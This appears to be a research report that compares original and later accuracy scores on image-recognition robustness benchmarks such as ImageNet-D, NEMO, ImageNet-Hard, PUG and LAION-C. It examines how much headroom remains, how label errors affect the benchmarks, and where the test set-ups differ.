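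Two of the cells for image-text models can be compared with the release scores. With the full list, an image-text model gets an image right if the correct class scores higher than the highest-scoring wrong class. When a model picks its own wrong options, that wrong class is always among them, so the model gets the same images right with four options as with the full list, as long as the prompts are the same in both steps.

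SigLIP's scores in the column headed SigLIP are therefore its ordinary zero-shot scores, which are 65% on backgrounds and 61% on both textures and materials. Their average, weighted by the number of images, is about 64%. The rest of the table fits this reading, because each image-text model scores lowest on the wrong options it selected itself, as it must if no other set of wrong options can be harder for it.

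By the same argument, CLIP ViT-L/14-336's 14% is a full-list score. But the model was one of the four surrogates used in the filtering, so it would have scored zero under Zhang and colleagues' conditions. The 14 points must come from a difference in set-up, such as the prompt wording, class list or image processing. That difference may have been enough for the model to correctly classify images it had only narrowly got wrong. A model that wasn't used in the filtering should be less sensitive to such differences, but they could still account for a few points of any later gain.

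SigLIP's lead is much larger than that. Its score of 64% closes 54% of the headroom between the best CLIP score at release, 21.96%, and a ceiling of 100%, or 61% if the ceiling is the workers' 91.09% agreement. Kisel and colleagues measured SigLIP at 82.40% on their ImageNet images, which would leave a gap of roughly 18 points between ImageNet and the generated images, compared with 46 for CLIP ViT-B/16. The two SigLIP scores come from different class lists and possibly different versions of the model, so the 18-point estimate is loose.

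SigLIP was released in 2023, before ImageNet-D. If Zhang and colleagues had included it, the best image-text score at the benchmark's release would have been around 64% instead of 22%. The published gap was largely specific to CLIP and to classifiers trained on ImageNet. SigLIP was trained on different data and was not used to choose the images.

Apple's AIMv2, a more recent model, did worse than SigLIP. AIMv2 learns by predicting the next piece of an image and then the words of its caption. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025), a tutorial from the software company Voxel51, it scored 41.92% and CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 25.07%, with all of the benchmark's class names as options.

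Zhang and colleagues had reported 21.61% for that version of CLIP, so the change of set-up made a difference of about 3.5 points here. Measured from Sahota's own CLIP score, AIMv2 closes between 22% and 26% of the headroom, depending on the ceiling. The comparison covers only the one version of AIMv2 available for zero-shot classification, at a fairly low image resolution. Still, a trend line fitted to the scores by date could mislead, because the newer model would appear to undo half of the older one's progress.

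### Have multimodal models improved on it?

The LLaVA scores cannot be converted in the same way, because a language model does not rank each name in a fixed list independently of the others. The closest comparison uses the best score in the release paper and the best LLaVA score in Tu and colleagues' test with CLIP's wrong options. The release paper's best score was 72.9% with two options. The best LLaVA score was about 59% overall, from a model with a SigLIP encoder and Llama 2. After correction for guessing, the scores are 46% and 45%. This comparison shows no progress, but we had little reason to expect any, since these models belong to the same generation as those in the release paper.

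LLaVA's score on backgrounds depended heavily on its language model. With the CLIP encoder and CLIP's wrong options, it scored 37% with Mistral, 49% with Llama 2 and 57% with Vicuna, while CLIP alone scored 14%. All four used the same frozen image encoder, so the encoder's output must contain a good deal of information about the object that CLIP doesn't use when it compares images with captions. Some errors on ImageNet-D therefore occur because the model matches the image to the wrong word, even though the encoder has captured enough information to identify the object.

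Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model contributes outside knowledge where CLIP's matching is weak. Selection may be the simpler explanation. CLIP's matching was known to fail on these images and options, so almost any other way of reading the encoder's output would do better. SigLIP did not have this disadvantage, and adding a language model to it gave no advantage. Against SigLIP's own wrong options, LLaVA with a SigLIP encoder and Vicuna scored 59% on backgrounds and 48% on materials, while SigLIP alone scored 65% and 61%.

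All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. Comparing a newer model with the multimodal models' scores from the benchmark's release would require using the same wrong answer options, which CLIP ViT-L/14 supplied.

### Edited photographs

ImageNet-D's images are entirely new, while three sets from 2023 modify existing images. ImageNet-E edits attributes of ImageNet photographs. LANCE uses a language model to propose changes to an image, such as a different setting, and an image generator to make them. Dataset Interfaces generates counterfactual versions of a dataset's images, showing its objects under conditions the user specifies.

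Two of the three appear in a comparison in *ObjectCompose* (2024), which introduces a similar set with new backgrounds behind the original objects. The figures below are averages over the comparison's seven ImageNet-type classifiers, which include ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and small vision transformers.

| Images | Accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs | 97.71 | |
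| ImageNet-E, lower setting for background texture | 95.50 | 2.21 |
| ImageNet-E, higher setting for background texture | 95.19 | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-E, adversarial setting | 90.21 | 7.50 |
| LANCE | 85.38 | 12.33 |
| ObjectCompose, background from the class name | 94.70 | 3.01 |
| ObjectCompose, background from an automatic caption | 91.08 | 6.63 |
| ObjectCompose, textured background | 81.55 | 16.16 |

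These losses are much smaller than those on ImageNet-D. DenseNet-161, which appears in both comparisons, lost 1.8 points on ImageNet-E at the lower setting and 12.1 on LANCE, but 55.1 on ImageNet-D. A new background alone evidently does not make even an older classifier misclassify most images. Zhang and colleagues attribute ImageNet-D's greater difficulty to generating new images and then keeping the hardest. They state that ImageNet-D lowers accuracy more than any of the three 2023 sets does, but their tables include no scores on those sets, so there is no figure to compare for Dataset Interfaces.

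The original photographs in the *ObjectCompose* comparison were already easy for the classifiers, which also keeps the losses small. ResNet-50 scored 98.5% on them, more than 20 points above its usual ImageNet accuracy. The figures are therefore not the gaps that would have been measured for ImageNet-E and LANCE at their release.

At ImageNet-E's two ordinary settings, a new model could gain only about 2 points before it matched the seven classifiers' accuracy on the unedited pictures, so a later score on the same photographs could show little improvement. Most of the benchmark's range was used up before any image-text model was tested on it. LANCE and the textured backgrounds leave 12 to 16 points, which is enough to show an improvement but much less than ImageNet-D leaves.

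The loss was 3 points when the prompt for the new background came from the class name, and 16 points when it asked for rich, colourful or distorted textures. The same generator and objects can therefore produce an easy test or a fairly hard one, without any filtering by a surrogate model.

### Fruit in the wrong colour

*NEMO* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2024) asks both people and models to identify fruit in colours it never has, such as a blue mango. The team collected ten photographs each of 45 kinds of fruit from the internet, then used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make ten more of each in an unnatural colour suggested by GPT-4o. They removed or regenerated any image in which people could no longer identify the fruit, but did not use models' errors to select images.

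Each of the 900 images comes with three questions. The first asks for the object's name without giving any options. The second offers four options, and the third offers three wrong options plus "all other options are incorrect". The team asked the second and third questions four times, reordering the options each time, because models tend to pick some letters more often than others.

The table shows accuracy (%) for people and for a few of the 26 multimodal models tested, in the versions available in October 2024.

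| | Original fruit, average | Recoloured fruit, average | Recoloured, no options | Recoloured, four options | Recoloured, no correct option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 98.0 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 69.1 | 56.2 | 77.6 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 66.4 | 49.6 | 72.0 | 77.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 84.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 83.6 | 39.1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 66.5 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 80.6 | 15.0 |
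| MiniGPT-4 13B | 42.2 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 7.3 |

GPT-4o's gap at release was 22.4 points, but people also lost 8.9 points. Colour helps people tell a clementine from a plum, so a picture without that clue contains less information. A reasonable ceiling for the recoloured fruit is therefore nearer 89% than 100%, which left GPT-4o about 20 points of room to improve.

NEMO's headroom at release depended on the question format. With four options, the benchmark was already nearly saturated. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored less than 5 points below the human average, a gap smaller than the spread among the human participants. Its 3-point lead over InternVL2-26B was only about 1.2 standard errors on 450 images. With no options, the best model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, scored 63.3%, 24 points below humans.

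The third question mostly tests whether a model will reject a list of options that omits the right answer. InternVL2-26B picked the right fruit 80.6% of the time when it was listed, but identified only 15.0% of the lists that omitted it. Its average of 49.6% is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises a blue mango. Scores on questions without answer options are better for tracking recognition.

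MiniGPT-4 came last on NEMO, although the same 13-billion-parameter version tied for first on ImageNet-D. On recoloured fruit with four options it scored 31.4%, not far above the 24.2% from random choices. The most likely reason for the difference is that ImageNet-D's images and wrong options both came from CLIP's mistakes, which puts models that use a CLIP encoder at a disadvantage, while MiniGPT-4 has an image encoder from the EVA family. That can't be the whole reason, because LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder and did just as well on ImageNet-D. MiniGPT-4 also tends to answer in full sentences, which may have lowered its score on NEMO, where the instructions asked for a single letter.

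Li, Mo and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better. Their example is LLaVA-NeXT, which averaged 47.0% on recoloured fruit with 32 billion parameters and 31.8% with 72 billion. However, the smaller model used a SigLIP image encoder and the larger one used CLIP. The three versions with the same CLIP encoder, at 8, 72 and 110 billion parameters, averaged 30.7%, 31.8% and 29.6%. A bigger language model therefore made almost no difference, and the switch to SigLIP seems to have added about 15 points. InternVL2 shows the same pattern, with averages between 24.8% and 32.7% for the four versions with a small image encoder and between 44.3% and 50.1% for the three with a much larger one.

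Most of the multimodal models did worse than their own image encoders, which the team tested separately by comparing each picture with the four answer names. Tu and colleagues found the same with SigLIP on ImageNet-D, but not with CLIP, whose mistakes had shaped that benchmark. On both benchmarks, a stronger image encoder is the most visible source of higher scores, and adding a language model often loses part of the gain.

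The models' accuracy fell in a similar way when Li, Mo and colleagues tested them on 260 generated images of fruit in unusual shapes and 218 of animals in unusual colours, drawn from 42 ImageNet classes. The models did worst on rare fruit such as salak and huckleberry, even in the original photographs. A later model could therefore improve on NEMO just by learning more about uncommon fruit. To show that it handles unusual colours better, it would have to narrow the gap between its scores on the original and recoloured images.

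## How much of the gap on ImageNet-Hard has closed?

The best published score on ImageNet-Hard rose only slightly, from 39.0% at its release in 2023 to 42.2% in November 2026, and the two scores come from different groups of models. No score turned up for any multimodal language model. Many of the labels also seem to be wrong, so there is less room for improvement than the low scores suggest.

### 324 attempts per image

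Taesiri and colleagues wanted images that CLIP ViT-L/14 could not recognise however they were framed. They resized each image so that its shorter side had one of 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size they cropped a 224-pixel square at nine positions, adding padding where the image was too small. The 324 versions ranged from a thumbnail of the whole scene to a close-up of one corner. They discarded any image that CLIP classified correctly in at least one version.

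Six of the seven sources were existing sets: ImageNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. The seventh was a new version of ImageNet-C. The original ImageNet-C crops each photograph before distorting it, which sometimes removes the object, so the team distorted uncropped photographs instead. They kept six of the 19 distortions, on which CLIP did badly: impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur.

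CLIP failed on 13,925 images, which the team cleaned in three steps:

1. They removed 295 unusable images, such as an entirely black one labelled "great white shark".
2. The first author flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of these, and 38 others judged 50 each. An image stayed if all three accepted its label, or if two did and everyone from the larger group who saw it agreed. This removed 2,280.
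3. They removed 370 images from four pairs of classes that are nearly the same, such as "tub" and "bathtub".

That left 10,980 images, each with one to four accepted labels. A model picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for each image and is right if its choice is one of that image's accepted labels.

ImageNet-Hard draws very unevenly on its seven source datasets. In a random sample of 600 images from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), 54% came from ImageNet, 30% from ImageNet-Sketch and 13% from ObjectNet. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R together supplied about 2%, because CLIP had correctly classified more than 98% of the images in each when allowed 324 attempts per image.

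Most of the roughly 5,900 images in the ImageNet half are probably distorted copies. CLIP failed on only 1.2% of the undistorted photographs, or about 600, when either the original label or a later relabelling counted as correct. Guo classes 4,551 of the 5,900 as unchanged, but by comparing 32-pixel thumbnails, on which noise or extra brightness would hardly show. The same photograph can appear up to seven times, once clean and once under each distortion, and if its label is wrong, the error counts each time.

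### Scores at release

The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for some of the models that Taesiri and colleagues tested, with the release gap in percentage points.

| Model | Input size (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 224 | 56.16 | 7.34 | 48.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 75.75 | 14.74 | 61.01 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 224 | 77.69 | 16.57 | 61.12 |
| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 75.75 | 18.52 | 57.23 |
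| EfficientNet-L2 | 800 | 88.40 | 39.00 | 49.40 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 224 | 75.03 | 1.86 | 73.17 |

AlexNet has the smallest gap only because it had the least accuracy to lose. CLIP is near zero because the set was built from its own failures, and a version with 336-pixel input did little better, at 2.02%. The team also tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source library of CLIP-type models trained on other data. All scored below 16%, so even the best was behind ViT-B/32, an ordinary classifier. CLIP had been far ahead of that classifier on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

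Among the OpenCLIP models, better training data raised scores about as much as a large increase in model size. ViT-L/14 scored 10.13% when trained on two billion LAION images and 15.60% when trained on DataComp, a more carefully filtered web collection. The much larger ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION, scored 15.93%.

### Does higher resolution help?

Taesiri and colleagues noticed that models with larger inputs tended to score higher. EfficientNet-B0 scored 16.57% with 224-pixel images, EfficientNet-B7 scored 23.20% with 600-pixel images, and EfficientNet-L2 scored 39.00% with 800-pixel images. But B7 and L2 are much bigger networks than B0, and L2 was also trained on a huge set of extra unlabelled images. The 800-pixel figure is slightly doubtful, since the paper's reference for L2 points to a version with "475" in its name.

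Input resolution made almost no difference between more closely matched models. Two OpenCLIP models of the same design, trained on the same image collection, scored 5.57% with 256-pixel input and 5.50% with 320-pixel input. The change in resolution was small and both models were weak, so a stronger model might still benefit from higher resolution.

Guo's later test of 103 classifiers also suggests that high resolution isn't essential. The best model on the ImageNet half of the benchmark was BEiTv2-L, a Microsoft network that takes 224-pixel images. It scored 62.5%, ahead of networks with inputs of up to 512 pixels. The test didn't include EfficientNet-L2, and nobody has reported that model's score on the ImageNet half alone.

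In a separate experiment, Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every image to 4K with GigaGAN, an image generator, and then shrank it to each model's input size. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 10.58 points to 28.42%, while CLIP ViT-L/14 lost 0.05 points. For a 224-pixel model, shrinking the image removes most of the detail the generator added. The experiment therefore shows that generated detail can reduce accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether real detail would improve it.

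### Hard images or wrong labels?

Taesiri and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to sort EfficientNet-L2's remaining mistakes, giving it the correct label and the wrong answer for each misclassified image. GPT-3.5 labeled 39.4% of the mistakes "common", meaning the two classes were related, such as a bucket and a barrel. It labeled the other 60.6% "rare", such as calling a cloak a jigsaw puzzle. Since EfficientNet-L2 got 61% of the images wrong, it made rare mistakes on about 37% of the benchmark.

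The team associates the rare mistakes with abstract images and with objects in unusual poses or forms, and suggests that some require reasoning about context. That may be right for many of the images, but GPT-3.5 received only the two names. If a photograph of a jigsaw puzzle is labeled "cloak", the correct answer looks as strange as a bad mistake. The split measures how different the names are, so it doesn't separate model errors from wrong labels.

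Taesiri and colleagues inspected the labels manually and estimated that 14.7% were still wrong after the cleaning. A perfect recogniser would then score about 85.3%, a rough ceiling. As with ImageNet's own labels, a model can score higher by repeating the labellers' mistakes, or lower by naming an object that is in the picture but not on the accepted list.

The estimate now looks much too low. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, drawing a box around every object a person would notice at once. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Guo traced 5,646 ImageNet-Hard images back to these photographs and could judge the labels of 5,464. In 32% of those, none of the accepted labels matched anything the annotators had boxed.

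The high error rate makes sense given how the images were selected. CLIP "fails" on a mislabelled photograph at any zoom level, even when it recognises the object. Some of the 32% may be less clear-cut, because a label for a small background object counts as wrong if the annotators did not notice the object. However, an older relabelling suggests an even higher error rate. Its annotators accepted none of the classes proposed to them for 39% of the traced images, compared with 6% of ImageNet's validation images overall.

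Guo had a volunteer check 200 labels from the sketches, ObjectNet photographs and other images without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 143 and judged 41% of those wrong. The same person missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on test items with known answers, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 57%. Two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked all but one of the 5,090 images from these sources, and both marked the label wrong for 35.6%.

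ObjectNet stands out, with 66% of labels judged wrong, though only 32 of its images were decidable. Its creators knew what they were photographing, so a "wrong" label may often mean that the object can't be recognised in the picture. This matters little for the accuracy ceiling, because even a perfect recogniser couldn't name such an object.

Weighted by source, about 36% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, or 44% after correcting for missed errors. The accuracy ceiling would then be around 64% or 56% instead of 85.3%. These figures are rough because the non-ImageNet part depends on a single volunteer. But the 32% error rate measured on the ImageNet half would alone make 16% or 17% of the whole benchmark's labels wrong, which is more than the original estimate.

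A model can score above such a ceiling by reproducing wrong labels, as BEiTv2-L did. Guo reports that 51% of its errors on the ImageNet half fell on images without a correct accepted label, which implies that it was marked correct for giving a wrong label on about 41% of all such images. It also matched the original label on 50.8% of the 697 images in which the annotators had found no ImageNet class. BEiTv2-L was trained on ImageNet's labels and had evidently learned the labellers' habits, as EVA-02 had in Kisel and colleagues' work.

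### Scores since 2023

Few people seem to have used the benchmark. In November 2025, Taesiri and colleagues' repository for it still listed only the scores from its release. A public leaderboard, HyperAI's *Image Classification On Imagenet Hard*, had two entries, EfficientNet-L2 at 39.00% and the 336-pixel CLIP at 2.02%.

Developers of new models mostly report results on older test sets instead of ImageNet-Hard, as in *DINOv3*. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives an average of 82.5% over ImageNet and five variants for the image encoder of ByteDance's multimodal model, but the variants don't include ImageNet-Hard. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and EVA-02, but on ImageNet itself. We found no ImageNet-Hard score for any of these models, though one may exist in a paper that mentions the benchmark only in passing.

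Guo's test is the exception. All 103 models had to choose from the full list of 1,000 classes, as in the benchmark's original evaluation, and the best scored 42.2% on the original labels. Its 3.2-point lead over EfficientNet-L2 is about 4.8 standard errors if the images are independent, which is too large for chance, but differences in image processing or software could explain some of it. Guo does not name the top model and has not yet released the individual scores.

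Perception Encoder was among the 103 models, so it scored at most 42.2%, about half its accuracy on ImageNet. This upper limit helps bound the progress of image-text models, whose best score at release was 15.93%. The next table gives the share of headroom closed for both groups under each ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | Best model of any kind (39.0% to 42.2%) | Image-text models in Guo's test (15.93% to at most 42.2%) |
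| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 5% | at most 31% |
| 85.3% (release estimate of label noise) | 7% | at most 38% |
| 64% (Guo's estimate) | 13% | at most 55% |
| 56% (Guo's estimate, corrected for missed errors) | 19% | at most 66% |

The choice of ceiling changes the result in the first column nearly fourfold, more than any plausible difference in test set-up would. Even the highest figure in that column is small for a three-year period. Newer models may have made more progress than these figures suggest, because the test left out SigLIP, EVA, DINOv3 and all multimodal language models. Two best scores are also not enough to measure how fast ImageNet-Hard is saturating, and without the other leading models' scores, we can't tell whether the top scores are close together.

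The best model on the ImageNet half was BEiTv2-L, which dates from 2022, a year before the benchmark. It beat Perception Encoder, from 2025. This doesn't seem to be mainly because BEiTv2-L had learned the labellers' habits. When Guo rescored the models by accepting only classes that the new annotators had found in each photograph, none of the top ten moved by more than two places.

BEiTv2-L got at most about 19% of the other half right, which consists of sketches, ObjectNet photographs and other images, because its overall score can't be above 42.2%. Image-text models do comparatively better on these images. Guo used the ordinary classifiers to predict a model's score from its ImageNet accuracy, then compared 22 image-text models with that prediction. They scored 12.5 points below it on the ImageNet half and 6.5 points above it on the rest. A single overall score doesn't show this difference,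 and a later model could raise its overall score just by getting better at drawings.

Wrong labels explain only some of the remaining errors. When Guo added the corrected classes to the accepted answers, the best overall score rose from 42.2% to 55.5%. Some valid answers were probably still marked wrong, because the corrections outside the ImageNet half came from the two multimodal judges, which miss about a third of the errors that the volunteer found. The stricter scoring of the ImageNet half is a better guide to how much room for improvement is left. On the 4,767 images that show an ImageNet class, BEiTv2-L scored 65.3% when only the classes found in each image counted as correct, so it still got about a third of them wrong.

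## How much of the gap on controlled-factor images has closed?

Nobody seems to have published the later scores needed to answer this for most controlled-factor sets. PUG's test of spatial relations is a partial exception, and CLIP still scored around chance on it in 2025, two years after its release. LAION-C has no comparable newer scores, but models had already nearly saturated one of its six distortions when the benchmark came out.

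### Scenes from a game engine

Two photographs rarely differ in only one respect. To make images that do, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) built scenes in the Unreal video-game engine for *PUG*. They collected 3D models of objects and places and loaded them into a program controlled by a short Python script. The script sets the object, background, size, surface texture, lighting and camera angle, and the program returns an image in about a second. Changing one setting produces a second image that differs only in that setting.

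PUG: ImageNet, the part of PUG meant for image classifiers, has 88,328 images, 122 for each of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. The images cover 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 7 light intensities, 18 camera angles and 18 object orientations. Only one factor changes at a time, so slightly more than half of the images vary the background.

The table shows top-1 accuracy (%) at release for seven of the 11 models. Yaw means turning the camera or object sideways, and roll means rotating it like a steering wheel.

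| Model | ImageNet | Camera yaw | Camera roll | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 13.6 | 29.5 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 34.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.0 | 41.8 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 19.1 | 42.0 |
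| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 45.6 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 6.1 | 30.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (400 million images) | 62.9 | 41.7 | 22.1 | 41.6 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 34.4 | 5.7 | 24.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2 billion images) | 66.6 | 44.0 | 24.1 | 43.8 | 21.8 | 42.2 | 34.7 | 3.3 | 26.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 35.7 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 33.0 |

Swin, trained only on ImageNet, was the best of the 11 models on every factor except texture. CLIP had no clear lead, although it had been far ahead of ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Increasing CLIP's training data from 400 million to 2 billion web images raised its ImageNet accuracy by 3.7 points but its accuracy on most PUG factors by only about 2 points, and its accuracy on the lighting images fell. Bordes and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the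 factors.

At release, Swin scored 31 points lower on the size images than on ImageNet, 42 lower on background and 65 lower on light. These gaps don't isolate the effect of each factor, because the images are also computer-generated, unlike ImageNet's. A cleaner measure would compare each image with the same object in its default setting, but the published table doesn't include that comparison.

It is also unclear what a perfect recogniser could score. Bordes and colleagues report no human accuracy alongside these results, and some of the light settings may be too dark or too bright for anyone to recognise the object. Rendering itself doesn't rule out high accuracy. In a companion set of animals, a ResNet-50 trained on scenes with 50 backgrounds reached 80% on 14 backgrounds it had never seen. But that network was trained on rendered images, so its score is weak evidence of how well a model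 trained on photographs could do.

### Later scores on PUG: ImageNet

A year after PUG: ImageNet was released, *UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 image-text models on 53 benchmarks, including PUG. The models were well suited to a follow-up, as they included SigLIP, EVA-02 and several trained on carefully filtered web data, but the paper gives the PUG result only as a bar in a chart of medians. Across ten object-recognition sets that include PUG, the 59 models averaged 60.0% and the best one averaged 77.1%. These averages also cover simple sets such as CIFAR-10, so they don't show how the models did on PUG.

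UniBench treats PUG: ImageNet as a single test with 151 classes, whereas the release paper reports each factor separately. If every image counts equally, the release scores average roughly 35% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 42% for Swin. These averages can be compared with a later overall score if the list of classes is the same. No later scores by factor seem to have been published, so we cannot tell whether newer models have improved as much on lighting, for example, as on size.

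### Which animal is on the left?

PUG: SPAR tests whether image-text models understand scenes with more than one object. It has 43,560 images of 32 animals against 10 backgrounds. Some images show one animal, and others show two, side by side or one above the other. The animals may also have an artificial blue, red, grass or stone surface.

Bordes and colleagues made the task harder in steps. The model first picks the right background, then the animal, then the animal's position, and so on up to two animals in known positions, with 10,240 possible captions. This separates failures to identify an animal from failures to locate it. Most models recognised the backgrounds, and all did much worse with two animals than with one.

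In a second test, the model only has to choose between the right caption and one with the relation or the attributes swapped. For a picture with an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, the wrong caption puts the camel on the left. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) among ten models.

| Question | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
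| One animal, left or right | 46.72 | 52.03 |
| One animal, top or bottom | 50.47 | 66.87 |
| Two animals, left and right | 53.17 | 56.23 |
| Two animals, top and bottom | 51.15 | 60.26 |
| Two animals, blue and red | 51.74 | 57.32 |
| Two animals, grass and stone | 49.92 | 57.28 |

The models' scores are close together and far from 100%, which is stagnation rather than saturation. To train CLIP on the same kind of question, Bordes and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 250,000 rendered scenes with captions about positions and attributes. Its average on ARO, an older test of relations, rose by 8 points, but its left-right accuracy on PUG: SPAR barely changed, going from 49.84% to 50.78% with one animal and from 54.42% to 54.23% with two.

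The team takes this as evidence against ARO, where many wrong captions are so absurd ("the grass eating the horse") that a model can reject them without using the picture. The same doubt applies to UniBench's finding that NegCLIP, a small model trained on captions with swapped words, had the best average on six relation benchmarks, because four of those benchmarks are parts of ARO. NegCLIP was also one of the ten models in the table above, so it can't have scored more than about 57% on left and right with two animals.

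Two years later, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) used PUG: SPAR to test whether CLIP connects each attribute to the right animal. CLIP chose the right caption 51% of the time. This mostly confirms the original result, because CLIP had not changed.

In a more informative experiment, they next froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a simple linear classifier for each animal to read its attribute from the encoder's output. On combinations of animal and attribute that were absent from training, the classifiers were right 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the encoder records which animal is blue, but the information gets lost when CLIP compares the image with a caption.

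Part of the 99% could come from a flaw in PUG: SPAR. Blue and grass-textured animals always stand on the left, and red and stone-textured ones on the right, so a classifier can infer the attribute from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues made a corrected set, PUG:SPARE, where each attribute appears on both sides. On this set, the classifiers still reached 95% with eight attributes to choose from, while CLIP chose correctly between two captions exactly half the time.

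The problem doesn't seem limited to rendered animals. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested left-right captions on photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 51.0%, and a version trained on two billion LAION images scored 51.6%. The paper then used the same encoders, without further training, to measure how relevant each image patch was to each object's name, and compared the average positions of the two objects' relevant patches. Accuracy rose to 83.9% and 85.7%.

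*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that when the spatial word in a caption was swapped, the image matched the original caption better than the altered one in only 34.0% of cases, which is worse than guessing. For swapped colours, the figure was 61.6%.

A score near 50% on PUG: SPAR is a poor predictor of how soon the benchmark will saturate, because the encoders already contain much of the information they need. A different way of extracting it could raise scores sharply without a new generation of models. Multimodal language models use image encoders differently, but none seems to have a published score on PUG: SPAR.

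### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C varies the distortion instead of the scene. Li and colleagues selected 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, 273 for each of 16 broad classes such as bird, boat, chair and tool, and excluded pictures that showed objects from two of these classes. They applied six distortions to each photograph at five strengths, which produced 131,040 images.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
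| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace square tiles | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Strips shift sideways and colour channels separate | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, shifted by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent line segments replace the image | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover the image | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
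| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover the image | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares become alternately lighter and darker | Brightness changes by 50 | Brightness changes by 150 to 255 |

The team set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, did no better than chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. The other levels lead up to it gradually. Making the strongest level this hard leaves room for better models to score higher, but some images may contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. At the strongest settings, the shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object.

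To find out how much information the distorted images still contained, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on the same distortions. Its average accuracy of 87.7% is a rough ceiling. The next table compares its top-1 accuracy (%) with that of models not trained on the distortions and of the best human participant on each distortion. EVA-G and EVA02-L were trained to fill in hidden parts of images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The CLIP model was also fine-tuned on ImageNet, so its scores aren't zero-shot.

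| Distortion | EVA-G | EVA02-L | CLIP ViT-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human | Fine-tuned ViT-H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 96.8 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 97.8 |
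| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 67.4 |
| Average | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 87.7 |

EVA-G had the best average on LAION-C, 67.5%, 22 points below its ImageNet accuracy. That difference understates the gap at release, because LAION-C has only 16 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. On undistorted photographs with the same 16 classes, ViT-H scored 99.8% before the extra training, compared with 57.3% on LAION-C. The same comparison for EVA-G would probably show a gap of more than 30 points.

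GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were tested on 48,000 of the images and given the list of classes with a short description of each. They scored 13 and 17 points below EVA-G, respectively. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are only an early baseline for multimodal models.

### Did the models beat people?

The human scores come from a laboratory test with 19 students and 11,400 trials. In each trial, a student looked at an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The average student scored 47.0%. The best human average of 55.2% seems to combine several people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions.

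The best person and the best model scored within 5 points of each other on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines. The best model was ahead by 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from a few years earlier, when people did far better than models on distorted images.

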